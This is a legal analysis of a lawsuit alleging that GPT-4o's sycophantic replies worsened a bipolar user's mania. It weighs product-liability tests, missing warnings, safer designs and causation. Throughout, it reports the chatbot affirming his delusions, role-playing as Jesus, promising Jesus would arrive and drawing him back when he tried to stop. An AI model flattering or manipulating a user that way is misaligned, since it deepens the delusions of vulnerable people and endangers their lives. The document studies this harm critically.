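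Foreseeability helps with the second element, which covers foreseeable use and misuse, but it doesn't establish what ordinary consumers expect. For that, Lines needs to treat his illness as part of the circumstances. A bus passenger who can walk still expects the wheelchair ramp to hold a wheelchair, and a healthy user can likewise have an expectation about what ChatGPT will do when someone else is in crisis. Paragraph 156 seems to take this approach, since it refers to what a reasonable consumer would expect "during a mental health crisis". The approach is risky because the court in *Harcourt* doubted that adults had any settled expectation about toddlers and cars, even though adults know about toddlers.

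OpenAI will also compare Lines to a person with an allergy. In *Morson v. Superior Court* (2001), an appeal court refused to apply the test to latex gloves that had caused allergic reactions. Another appeal court did the same in *Trejo v. Johnson & Johnson* (2017), where a man had developed a rare and severe skin disease after taking over-the-counter Motrin. The court called this an idiosyncratic reaction to a drug that Americans used about 100 million times a year. OpenAI can argue that GPT-4o was likewise harmless to nearly everyone, and that Lines's illness explains why it was dangerous to him.

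The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see that something is wrong when a chatbot tells a frightened man that he is "consecrated", whereas the gloves and the Motrin looked normal and only an expert could explain why they injured a few people. Lines can also cite *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products* (1985), in which an appeal court let jurors apply the test to tampons blamed for toxic shock syndrome. Experts disagreed about the cause of the illness, but the court thought the plaintiff had every right to expect that a seemingly harmless product wouldn't make her seriously ill. But *West* is older than *Soule*, and the allergy cases are more recent.

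When only a limited group uses a product, experts may testify about what that group expects. Lines might want a psychiatrist to testify about what people with bipolar disorder expect from ChatGPT, but this exception probably doesn't apply because it is for specialized products, and people with bipolar disorder are a small part of ChatGPT's audience. His lawyers also need ChatGPT to be a mass-market product for the earlier argument about strict liability.

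### The disability argument

In paragraphs 135 to 138, the lawyers argue that OpenAI gave disabled users a worse product than everyone else. They allege that OpenAI denied Lines "full and equal advantages, privileges, and services" because of his disability. That wording closely follows California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires businesses to treat people equally regardless of disability and other characteristics. But the lawyers never name the act, and none of the seven counts relies on it.

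They may have left out the Unruh Act claim because it would be hard to win. A plaintiff usually has to prove intentional discrimination, and OpenAI offered the same GPT-4o to everyone. Intent doesn't have to be proved if the conduct also violates the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, but in *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022) a California appeal court held that the federal act doesn't cover a purely online business with no physical place for customers to visit.

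The argument has no count of its own, so it mostly serves to show that OpenAI should have anticipated users like Lines. The lawyers could also amend the sixth count, on unfair competition, to list an Unruh violation among OpenAI's allegedly unlawful practices, but they would still have to prove the violation.

The argument could damage the first count. Paragraph 138 describes GPT-4o as "uniquely dangerous to him because of his disability", which would help OpenAI's lawyers if they quoted it alongside the latex-glove case. Lines can avoid the contradiction by saying that the design was unsafe for anyone losing touch with reality, including people with no diagnosis, and that his disorder increased the danger. This would also lead to a better remedy, a chatbot that responds carefully to delusional statements from any user. His lawyers fault OpenAI for offering no "modification, accommodation,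 or warning" to users with serious mental illness, but many people with bipolar disorder wouldn't want ChatGPT to single them out when they make ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

### The missing warnings

Lines's second count, for strict liability, and his fourth, for negligence, allege that OpenAI should have warned users about these dangers. For the second count, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires him to prove that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, and that it presented a substantial danger in foreseeable use. He must also show that ordinary consumers wouldn't have recognized the risk, that OpenAI didn't adequately warn them, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in his injury. A reasonable explanation for not warning users would be a defense only to the negligence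 count.

The second and fourth counts overlap heavily. The jury in *Trejo* found the maker of Motrin negligent for failing to warn but not strictly liable for the same failure, and the appeals court called those findings fatally inconsistent and ordered a new trial. The fourth count is therefore most useful to Lines if he loses the second on the ground that ChatGPT isn't a product.

Lines's lawyers wanted warnings about dependency and the danger to vulnerable people, as well as explicit advice not to use GPT-4o in place of human relationships. The complaint doesn't mention the notice displayed below ChatGPT's message box at the time, which said that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. That is reasonable advice for someone looking up a date, but it doesn't warn a person with bipolar disorder that the chatbot might agree with his delusions.

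One paragraph of the fourth count alleges that responses such as crisis hotline information gave users a false impression of safety. This allegation fits the case badly, because Lines complains that he did not receive a hotline number on the last evening, and his lawyers quote no earlier reply that contained one.

OpenAI had written about the risk of dependency in GPT-4o's system card, so the risk was knowable. On March 21, 2025, the day GPT-4o allegedly began replying as Jesus, the company published research showing a correlation between emotional use of ChatGPT and loneliness. That research is better evidence for a warning about attachment than for one about delusions. The lawyers also quote Altman's remark that people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". He appears to have said this on a podcast in July 2025, after the overdose, while discussing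 whether such conversations should be legally confidential.

A maker also isn't liable for failing to warn if the injury would have happened even with a warning. On March 22, Lines complained to the chatbot of "GPT manipulation", so OpenAI can argue that he already knew what a warning would have told him. But the complaint also shows that he could still doubt the chatbot, and GPT-4o allegedly responded by trying to prove that it was real. A warning in small print would have been unlikely to counter that response. A plain-language interruption from OpenAI, outside the role-play, might have done more, but that would be a change to the design and belongs in the first count.

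The lawyers also suggest that a warning would have led his friends and family to monitor his use. But the warning would have appeared only on his screen, and by late March he had withdrawn from them.

A warning would have been most likely to help in the fall of 2024, when Lines told ChatGPT about his diagnosis. He was reading clinical literature and seeing professionals regularly, so he might well have taken seriously a notice that chatbots can reinforce mania. He could have turned off memory, or asked his doctor or someone close to him to watch for changes in how he used ChatGPT. The main evidence for this would be his own testimony, and OpenAI would point out that he kept using ChatGPT after he began to suspect it was manipulating him.

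## Weighing the design's risks against its benefits

If Judge Schulman rejects the consumer-expectation test, Lines can still use the risk-benefit test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. This test suits a chatbot better because experts can tell the jury what OpenAI could have built instead and what that would have cost. The experts will also make the trial longer and more expensive. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, an article for lawyers who represent injured people, calls the test "a tougher path to a plaintiff's verdict".

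### How the test works

The test comes from *Barker*, the case about the loader on a slope. Ray Barker's experts testified that the machine needed a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (arms that brace a vehicle against the ground). The manufacturer's experts replied that the loader was too bulky to roll over completely and that a seat belt would have made escape harder.

Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, listed five factors that can help a jury settle such a dispute: how grave the danger was, how likely it was, whether a safer alternative design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. To illustrate a drawback, he cited an earlier case in which a car's fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but increased the danger in more common accidents. Chatbot safeguards can involve the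 same trade-off, since a rule that protects one user in crisis may harm another.

Jurors apply the test with hindsight, so they can use what people have learned since March 2025 about chatbots and delusions. They can also find the design defective even if OpenAI took every reasonable precaution. But they judge feasibility as of the time of manufacture. For GPT-4o that presumably means early 2025, when OpenAI released the versions Lines was using.

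The test helps Lines mainly through its burden of proof. Under a 2010 draft of the Judicial Council of California's *1204. Strict Liability*, the standard jury instruction, he must prove that OpenAI made or supplied GPT-4o, that he suffered harm while using it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. If he does, the jury must decide for him unless OpenAI proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so Lines wins if jurors think the two are evenly balanced. Tobriner placed this burden on manufacturers because they know far more than an injured customer about what another design would have involved.

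OpenAI could also argue that Lines misused ChatGPT. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability*, once a plaintiff produces evidence that his use was foreseeable, the manufacturer has to prove misuse. Misuse is a complete defense only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury, though lesser misuse can reduce the damages. Given what OpenAI saw in early testing, it would have trouble arguing that Lines's use was unforeseeable.

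Lines doesn't have to prove that a feasible safer design existed, but he would be unwise not to try, because few jurors will find a design defective without seeing a better one.

### Which benefits count

In paragraph 157 of the complaint, Tech Justice Law alleges that the risks of GPT-4o's design substantially outweigh any benefits. If the jury treats "the design" as the whole of GPT-4o, OpenAI can call students, programmers and lonely people to testify that it was useful to them, and the benefits will look enormous. Lines should define the design more narrowly. If he challenges only GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users, the relevant benefits are those a less agreeable chatbot wouldn't have provided.

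OpenAI can argue that people liked GPT-4o's manner, and a jury may count that as a benefit. In *Bell v. Bayerische Motoren Werke* (2010), a California appeal court let jurors treat a car's appearance as a benefit, because people don't buy cars only for transport. A chatbot's warmth seems to matter to many users at least as much as a car's looks matter to buyers.

But a chatbot can be warm without endorsing delusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the October 27 post that Lines's lawyers cite repeatedly, includes a sample reply to someone who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply is sympathetic throughout and tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this. If OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o to write like that in early 2025, the company will have difficulty naming a benefit of the design Lines encountered.

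### What the October 2025 figures show

The post is relevant to the second factor, the likelihood of harm. Its estimate for psychosis and mania works out to 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but the complaint gives the number as 800,000. The lawyers are more accurate about the estimate that 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people, and they wrote "well over one million".

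Neither figure counts people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of the 560,000 would have been ill whatever software they used, and some probably weren't ill at all, since OpenAI explains in a footnote that its detection system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. But the figures show that many people in Lines's condition used ChatGPT every week, so it could injure many of them even if the chance of making each one worse were small.

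The lawyers make a more serious mistake in paragraph 142. They write that OpenAI's expert evaluators found later models complying with the company's standards only 27 percent of the time in challenging mental health conversations. From this they infer that GPT-4o was probably responding badly in about 73 percent of "critical mental health interactions". The post reports three pairs of test scores, along with clinicians' separate comparisons of the October model with GPT-4o:

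| Type of difficult conversation | August GPT-5, replies meeting OpenAI's standards | October GPT-5, replies meeting OpenAI's standards | Clinicians' comparison: fewer undesired replies from October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The 27 percent figure is for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, 2025, almost five months after the overdose. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact score as 0.273 and explains that language models, not clinicians, did the grading. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

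The score is still weak evidence that GPT-4o would have done badly. Clinicians preferred the October model to GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said in August that even the original GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. But nobody can calculate a failure rate for GPT-4o from these numbers. OpenAI's lawyers could just as easily assume that the October model's 8 percent failure rate reflects 39 percent fewer failures than GPT-4o's, which would put GPT-4o at about 13 percent. That estimate would be no sounder than 73 percent, because the clinicians and the automated graders were scoring different things.

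Lines's lawyers should ask for the test itself. OpenAI ran it retrospectively on the August model, so it could presumably run it on the January and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. Without those results, the most useful comparison in the table is between the August model's scores of 27 percent on delusions and 77 percent on self-harm. OpenAI designed both tests to be hard. They may not be equally difficult, but the gap fits OpenAI's admission that its early safeguards concentrated on acute self-harm.

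### The copyright comparison

The complaint's main evidence that a safer design was feasible is the comparison in paragraphs 125 and 157 with OpenAI's copyright safeguards. The lawyers give no source for their claim that OpenAI protected publishers by ending conversations rather than just refusing requests.

Even if the claim were true, it would establish only part of what Lines needs to prove. An automatic cut-off requires a way to stop the conversation and a way to recognize when to stop it. OpenAI's cut-off for unapproved voices shows that it had a way to stop a conversation. Recognizing a crisis is much harder than recognizing a request for a chapter of a novel, which is usually obvious from one message. The meaning of Lines's request to be taken home depended on weeks of earlier conversation. Mistakes about a crisis are also more serious, because someone wrongly treated as suicidal or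 as safe may come to real harm, while a user wrongly refused a song lyric can look it up elsewhere.

The comparison was much closer in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2018. William Kim lost control of a Toyota pickup and went off a mountain road. He argued that electronic stability control should have been standard on the truck. Toyota already made it standard on some of its sport-utility vehicles, one of its engineers had recommended the same for the pickup, and an expert put the extra cost at $300 to $350 per truck. Toyota argued that the truck was safe without the system and that the system wouldn't have prevented the crash, and the jury found no defect.

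*Kim* also limits how OpenAI can use evidence of its competitors' practices. Toyota had shown that no other manufacturer made stability control standard on pickups. The court distinguished "what is done" in an industry from "what can be done", and held that such evidence can help a jury assess feasibility and cost but can't excuse a design merely because everyone else used it. If other chatbots in early 2025 also went along with delusions, that would be some evidence that the problem was hard to fix, but it wouldn't be a defense.

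### Ending the conversation

A cut-off would have been easy to install in early 2025, but it might have stopped a great many of the wrong conversations. Suppose that a detector catches 95 percent of the 560,000 weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These accuracy rates are assumptions, and they are probably generous. The results for one week would be:

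| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 532,000 | 28,000 | 560,000 |
| Everyone else | 7,994,400 | 791,445,600 | 799,440,000 |

Only about 6 percent of the flags would be right, because 1 percent of the healthy group far outnumbers everyone in the other group. For half the flags to be right, OpenAI would need a detector that wrongly flagged only about one healthy user in 1,500.

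Knowing more about the user would help a lot. If 1,000 people had told ChatGPT that they have bipolar disorder, and 20 of them were in an episode that week, the same detector would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag about 10, so roughly two-thirds of its flags would be right. This is the best argument for Lines's complaint that OpenAI's systems took no account of his diagnosis. But OpenAI would have to keep a record of users' psychiatric conditions and watch some people more closely because of them.

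Ending every flagged conversation would cut off about 8 million people a week by mistake. They would include novelists, believers discussing a vision, and parents asking what to do about a manic son. Some of them would start a new chat, but so would some of the people who were ill.

A cut-off may not help those people either. Crisis counselors generally try to keep a distressed person talking, because the worst of a suicidal impulse may pass and the conversation gives them time to arrange help. Someone whose chatbot goes silent could take it as one more rejection. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October changes, and in the sample reply about the aircraft, the chatbot continues the conversation. It suggests breathing exercises, names people the user could contact, gives the number of the 988 crisis line, and then says "Let's keep talking." OpenAI chose the example, so it isn't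 strong evidence of what clinicians generally recommend. The clinicians who rated the models' replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Lines can reasonably answer that counselors keep people talking because the conversation is doing them good. It would be indefensible for a counselor to keep a caller on the line by claiming to be Jesus. On March 22, when Lines was angry that Jesus hadn't come, ending the role-play would probably have been safer than continuing it, and OpenAI could have done that without ending the conversation. On the last evening, after Lines indicated that he had taken an overdose, simply cutting off the conversation might have been the worst response, because he needed to be told to call for emergency help.

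Clinicians would have less reason to oppose a narrower rule requiring chatbots to let people end a conversation when they want to. Such a design would have almost no drawbacks. Tech Justice Law alleges that on April 5 Lines tried to stop talking to GPT-4o, and it answered with long messages that drew him back in. That exchange came after the overdose, however, so it can help explain only his slow recovery.

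### A gentle check instead

The same detector looks much better if a flag leads to a short check instead of a shutdown. ChatGPT could step out of any role-play, say that it is software, ask whether the user has been sleeping, and offer a number to call. With 15 false alarms for each correct flag, an intervention is worthwhile if the average benefit to a person in crisis is more than 15 times the average harm to a person flagged by mistake. A shutdown might not meet that standard, but a short check probably would, since most people flagged by mistake would lose a few seconds and perhaps feel annoyed.

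The answers would also help ChatGPT distinguish real cases from false alarms. If 80 percent of the people who are ill, and 5 percent of the others, replied in a way that confirmed the concern, about 426,000 people who are ill and 400,000 who aren't would remain flagged, so slightly more than half of the remaining flags would be correct. OpenAI could then justify a more intrusive response, such as firmly refusing to resume the role-play or offering to contact someone the user trusts.

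A check would work best early in an episode. On March 1 Lines volunteered that he might be in a delusion, and he might have answered a direct question about sleep or medication honestly. By March 23 he might have dismissed the same question as a test of faith.

OpenAI's later work suggests that less intrusive safeguards needn't spoil the product. In 2026 the company introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize danger that emerges over several messages. In internal tests, OpenAI found that everyday replies were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them. OpenAI would point out, however, that it developed the feature a year after the overdose.

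Lines's lawyers have made their case harder by asking for automatic termination. The jury isn't limited to the remedy the lawyers want from the judge, so at trial the lawyers could present the check as the safer alternative design and reserve termination for extreme cases.

### Crisis help and a safer model

Showing a crisis line was clearly feasible, because ChatGPT already did it when it recognized that a user was suicidal. It costs very little, and a person who doesn't need the number can ignore it. On the last evening, about an hour passed between Lines's request for help and his message saying he surrendered "wholly and completely". A jury could easily conclude that a safe design would have directed him to a human being during that hour. Whether he would have called is a question of causation.

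Bringing in a person automatically would be far more expensive. If trained staff spent ten minutes on each of the 8.5 million weekly flags in the example, OpenAI would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 826,000 cases that remained after a gentle check would take about 3,400. That is still a lot of people, but a company worth $300 billion would have trouble arguing that it couldn't hire them. Privacy may be the more serious objection, because in nearly half of those reviews, strangers would be reading the conversations of people who were fine.

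Sending Lines to a safer model is a less convincing proposal for March 2025, because OpenAI hadn't yet released the GPT-5 model it later used for this purpose. Lines would need evidence that another OpenAI model handled delusions better at the time.

He could argue instead that OpenAI should have trained GPT-4o itself to respond better. According to the October post, the company improved GPT-5 by defining the replies it didn't want, measuring how often they occurred, having clinicians review its definitions and write better replies, and training the model on the results. None of these steps seems to depend on a discovery made after March 2025. OpenAI was already training its models on examples of ideal replies. It lacked examples and tests about mania, and it could have hired clinicians to write them a year earlier.

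OpenAI's own results suggest that the training worked. Besides the scores in the table, OpenAI reported fewer poor replies in real use and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. These tests graded the model's replies, so a jury can't learn from them whether fewer users ended up in hospital.

The mental health training seems to have done little harm to the chatbot's accuracy. OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 percent for the August model to 44 percent for the October model, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. The training may not have caused either change. Even if it did, few jurors would think that two more correct answers in a hundred matter more than a chatbot's ability to recognize mania.

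Since October 2025, OpenAI has included delusions and mania in the standard safety tests for new models, but its 2026 work on danger that develops over time covers only self-harm and harm to others. That work might not cover a user who believes he is Christ, as Lines did on March 1, but hasn't mentioned death.

OpenAI also wrote that year that recognizing risks of this kind remains "a difficult, long-term challenge". Its lawyers will surely argue that the company could not have solved in early 2025 a problem it was still working on in 2026. That argument is fair when applied to the hints and metaphors of Lines's last evening, but weak when applied to the March 1 exchange, in which he said outright that he might be delusional.

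### Refusing to play God

OpenAI could also have added an instruction, or trained GPT-4o on examples of refusals, to stop it from speaking as a divine being. Either would have been simple to try, though its effect might have weakened over a long conversation. A complete ban would also affect people who know that the role-play is fiction, so a better rule would require ChatGPT to drop the role only when someone seems to believe that it is real. ChatGPT would again have to detect what the user believes, but this would be easier here because Lines repeatedly asked whether the speaker was real.

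As evidence that the refusal was feasible, he cites ChatGPT's reply on October 30, 2025, that it couldn't "role-play or impersonate a divine being". The lawyers attribute this reply to GPT-4o and conclude that OpenAI had the tools "all along". But by then OpenAI was routing sensitive chats to GPT-5, and Lines may not have had access to GPT-4o. In the count on unfair competition, the lawyers write that he paid for ChatGPT from at least May 2024 through June 2025. By October only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so unless he had kept or renewed his subscription, he was probably talking to GPT-5.

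The reply also wasn't entirely safe, because before refusing the role, ChatGPT offered to stay "spiritually and emotionally" with a man who had recently mistaken it for Jesus. The reply shows that by October OpenAI could get a chatbot to refuse this role at least once, but the training methods described in the October post are better evidence of what OpenAI could have done in March.

### Limits on memory and long sessions

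Limits on memory were feasible, since users could already turn the feature off. OpenAI could have made memory optional from the start or kept it from using anything related to health or religion. Users would have lost some convenience. But there is little evidence that either change would have helped Lines before his overdose.

Less memory would also make a crisis harder to detect. In the example of the 1,000 users with bipolar disorder, the flags became much more reliable because the system had their diagnosis. Lines could resolve this by proposing that OpenAI use sensitive details for safety and keep them out of ordinary replies. OpenAI would then hold psychiatric information and use it in ways users can't see, which some would find worse.

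A limit on session length would be just as easy to build, and there is better reason to expect it to work, because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, and lack of sleep can bring on mania or make it worse. By October 2025 OpenAI had added gentle reminders to take breaks, but users can easily dismiss them. A hard limit would interrupt people who are writing a book or fixing software. The complaint says that Lines used ChatGPT for hours and slept badly, but doesn't give the length of any session. His logs should show whether he was up all night using it. If he was, a pause in the small hours would be a sensible proposal, although it wouldn't have changed what GPT-4o told him on March 1.

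The best of these designs for Lines's case combines better training on delusions with a check that interrupts the role-play. Both look feasible for early 2025, and neither would have burdened other users much. If he can prove causation, OpenAI will struggle to show that the benefits of leaving them out outweighed the risks.

### Whether the jury can hear about later fixes

Much of this evidence concerns what OpenAI did after the overdose. Courts often keep such evidence from juries, because people might hesitate to repair a dangerous staircase if the repair could be used to show they had been careless. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of later precautions to prove "negligence or culpable conduct".

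California makes an exception for strict liability, letting juries hear about improvements made after an accident. The exception comes from *Ault v. International Harvester Co*. In 1964 a vehicle called the Scout fell 500 feet into a canyon, and a passenger blamed its aluminum gear box. Three years later the manufacturer switched to iron. Justice Mosk (1974) held that the jury could hear about the switch, since a strict-liability claim doesn't require proof of negligence or culpable conduct. He thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial.

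Justice Clark dissented, arguing that companies change their products for many reasons, including cost and appearance, and that jurors may mistake any change for an admission of fault. That objection is weak for the October update, because OpenAI said it made the changes to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI has a better argument that the update isn't relevant, because its October figures describe GPT-5, whereas International Harvester had changed a part in the same vehicle. Lines would need an expert to explain why the same training would have worked on GPT-4o.

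*Ault* makes the first count more valuable to Lines. The jury would hear his negligence claims at the same trial, so the judge would have to tell jurors not to treat the October changes as proof of negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service and dismisses the strict-liability counts, section 1151 would apply to the remaining claims. Lines might still be able to introduce some evidence of the changes, because Mosk noted that several decisions had treated later repairs as relevant to whether an improvement was feasible.

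Most American courts don't follow *Ault*. The treatise chapter *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* notes that a 1997 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 407 extended the exclusion to strict liability. In the federal case against OpenAI, Judge Seeborg would therefore probably exclude the October changes as proof of a defect, but he could admit them if OpenAI disputed that they had been feasible.

Mosk's reasoning also has a weakness when applied to OpenAI. The company would probably have improved ChatGPT's handling of delusions regardless of the rules of evidence, but it didn't have to publish the percentages. Lines's lawyers took the most damaging number they could find in that post and applied it to the wrong model. Another company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to fix the problem but keep the test results private.

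## Whether the design caused the suicide attempt

Even if a jury finds GPT-4o defective, Lines loses the first count unless he proves that the defect helped cause his injuries. The burden of justifying the design shifts to OpenAI only after he proves this. In paragraph 160 of the complaint, Tech Justice Law alleges that GPT-4o became intimate with Lines and then encouraged his delusions, which led to the attempt. Jurors could believe that GPT-4o made his mania worse and still doubt that this was why he overdosed.

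### What counts as a substantial factor

Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors decide whether the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed more than trivially. Judges usually add that a defect isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors would therefore have to decide whether Lines would probably have overdosed in March 2025 even with a safer chatbot.

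The law makes an exception when two causes would each have been enough alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. Lines might invoke it if jurors think his illness alone would have led to the overdose. The exception probably wouldn't help him, because he would have to show that the replies were also enough by themselves, and they are unlikely to have driven a healthy man to attempt suicide.

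Lines will need a psychiatrist to testify that the design was probably a cause, but the psychiatrist won't have to rule out every other cause. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a man blamed his bladder cancer on a diabetes drug, and the trial judge rejected the verdict in his favor because his expert hadn't adequately ruled out other causes. An appeals court restored the verdict because the mere possibility of another cause didn't make the expert's opinion worthless. In Lines's case, however, bipolar disorder is much more than a possible alternative cause.

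### Did GPT-4o make the episode worse?

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the suicide attempt resulted from a serious episode of an existing illness. The complaint describes three possible earlier causes: the brain injury in 2013, the diagnosis in 2024 and the episode on the plane in February 2025.

The brain injury is the weakest of these. Head injuries can raise the risk of later mood disorders, but this one happened twelve years before the overdose and doesn't explain why Lines became so ill that March. The diagnosis has the same limitation, because it shows that he was prone to mania, which was also true all through the previous fall.

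The February episode is a much more serious problem. Lines's lawyers write that he managed his disorder until March 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a manic episode that diverted an airliner on February 10. They also write that before March he had never had suicidal thoughts or such an intense episode. His medical records should help settle this, and by suing over his mental health he has given OpenAI a right to the relevant ones. If he had recovered by late February, he can argue that he got through one episode safely and that the next, with GPT-4o encouraging it, nearly killed him. If he never recovered, OpenAI can argue that untreated mania often escalates over several weeks. The complaint doesn't mention whether he saw a doctor after the crew removed him in Denver or was taking his medication that spring.

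Lines's religious preoccupation also began before the flight. His lawyers blame this on GPT-4o's updates and its very long answers, which they call "feedback loops". A sudden interest in scripture from a man who wasn't religious could equally have been an early symptom. To show that the chatbot was responsible, Lines would need winter replies that pushed him toward religion before he raised it, and his lawyers quote none.

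He also had delusions away from the chatbot. He told GPT-4o that on March 1 he had attended an event at a Chicago airport hotel, where he thought people were excluding him because he was the Son of Man. That same day, he mentioned to GPT-4o "external corroboration from people". OpenAI will want to know whether those people existed and who they were.

Lines's best evidence is that he kept doubting. On March 1 he worried that he was deluded, on March 22 he accused the chatbot of manipulation, and on March 23 he questioned whether his thoughts were real. Each time, GPT-4o's reply pushed him back toward certainty. A person who can still ask such questions has some insight into his illness, which matters a great deal to psychiatrists because patients with insight are more likely to accept help.

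A safer reply on March 1 would have told him that this sounded like mania and that he should call his doctor that day. He had read the clinical literature and was seeing professionals, so he might well have called. OpenAI can respond that he suspected mania on his own and apparently didn't call anyone. That is fair, but people often need someone else to confirm such a suspicion before they act on it, and he had asked the chatbot.

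Lack of sleep is another possible link between the design and the suicide attempt. His lawyers allege that long conversations left him sleep-deprived, which can worsen mania. This theory doesn't depend on what the replies said, so it could survive a First Amendment ruling that excluded their content. But mania also keeps people awake, which gives them more time to chat. The timestamps should show whether the late nights began before he deteriorated.

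His recovery complicates the theory because he came out of the episode, with professional help, while still using GPT-4o almost daily in April and May. OpenAI will ask how the chatbot could then have been driving the mania. Lines can answer that treatment can overcome something that is making a patient worse, as asthma medicine can work in a smoky house. The recovery does suggest that treatment mattered more than the chatbot, but the chatbot could still be a substantial factor without being the most important one.

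### Did the episode lead to the overdose?

People with bipolar disorder attempt suicide far more often than other people, and did so long before chatbots existed. The risk is highest in depression and in mixed states, which combine depression with the energy of mania. By March 28 Lines was writing that he was "just suffering", which sounds more like a mixed state than elation. OpenAI's expert could testify that such a change is common in the illness and needs no outside cause.

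That would explain why he was in danger but not the form his crisis took. Lines asked GPT-4o, which he believed was God, to take him out of "this timeline" and "reintegrate" him when it could. He seems to have been acting on a story the chatbot had helped write, in which Jesus would come for him in person.

The chronology also shows that GPT-4o promised on March 21 and 22 that Jesus would soon appear. When nobody came, Lines was furious and told GPT-4o to let him die. On the last evening he again became agitated because Jesus hadn't come, and that night he overdosed. His lawyers don't point out this pattern, but if the full log confirms it, a psychiatrist could explain how the broken promises contributed to his despair. That explanation would be more specific than the claim that GPT-4o "fueled" his illness, and it would make his despair much harder to attribute to bipolar disorder alone.

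Lines also doesn't need to prove both links. Jurors could decide that his mania would have followed the same course without ChatGPT but that its replies on March 28 encouraged him to act. They would then have to consider what a safer design would have done that evening, which depends on the defect they found.

| Safer design | When it could have helped | Likely effect on the episode | Likely effect on the overdose |
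|---|---|---|---|
| Honest replies to delusional statements | From March 1 | Good chance of helping while he still had doubts | Good chance of preventing it, if he had sought treatment |
| A check that interrupts the role-play | From March 21 | Some chance, especially on March 22 and 23 | Some chance, since he might have stopped waiting for Jesus |
| A crisis line | March 22 and 28 | Little | Uncertain, because he would have had to call |
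| Ending the conversation | March 22 and 28 | Some chance, if he had slept or spoken to someone | Uncertain, and it could have made him feel abandoned |
| Less use of memory | Throughout | Little evidence of any | Little evidence of any |

The estimates are rough, but they suggest a problem for Lines. It is easier to argue that missing safeguards, such as a cut-off, are product defects than that sycophancy is, and the argument is less vulnerable to a free-speech objection. But the case that sycophancy contributed to the suicide attempt is stronger, because it affected him for four weeks while he was still open to persuasion.

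Lines could also make a narrower claim about the hours after the overdose. In *Soule*, the case about the Camaro, General Motors had to pay only for injuries that the car's design made worse, not for the collision itself. Lines could similarly argue that a safe chatbot would have urged him to call emergency services when he indicated that he had overdosed. Several hours passed before rescuers found him. He later asked ChatGPT about severe nerve pain and foot drop, a weakness in lifting the front of the foot. Lying unconscious for hours can cause both by compressing a nerve, though his lawyers don't explain how he developed them. If his doctors attribute them to the delay, he could seek compensation for those injuries even if jurors think he would have overdosed anyway. He would still have to persuade jurors that he would have called emergency services if urged to.

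### What the chat log can prove

Psychiatrists usually have to reconstruct an episode from what the patient and relatives remember. Lines has dated chat logs that record much of what he believed, in his own words, along with GPT-4o's replies. They should show whether he or GPT-4o first raised an idea, and how long his doubts lasted.

The date of the "Then come" reply needs checking, because paragraph 6 places it on March 28 and paragraph 64 on March 23. The earlier date would put the exchange further from the overdose. It would also make the exchange more ambiguous, because according to paragraph 64 Lines went on to discuss working with GPT-4o on a "global existential problem", so he may not have meant that he wanted to die. The case could survive without this reply on the last evening, since Lines made a similar request on March 28 and GPT-4o again played along. But his lawyers put "Then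 come" in their opening pages, and if the date there is wrong, OpenAI could point out the mistake to a jury.

In late March, Lines wrote that he was going "offline", which was ambiguous at the time. On April 3 he used the same word for his suicide attempt. This supports reading the earlier message as a statement of intent, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's software should have detected that intent when he sent it.

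The log can't show what Lines would have done if the replies had been different. His experts could feed his messages to the March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and to a safer model, then compare the replies. That would be good evidence about the design, but after the first reply that differed, Lines might never have sent the remaining messages. The log also omits what he did and heard offline, including anything his friends, family or doctors told him.

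### What research can say about one person

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025. Lines's lawyers allege that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before then, and they use the studies to argue that ChatGPT fosters loneliness and that loneliness can bring on mania. The studies support part of the claim that ChatGPT fosters loneliness, but they don't address the link to mania.

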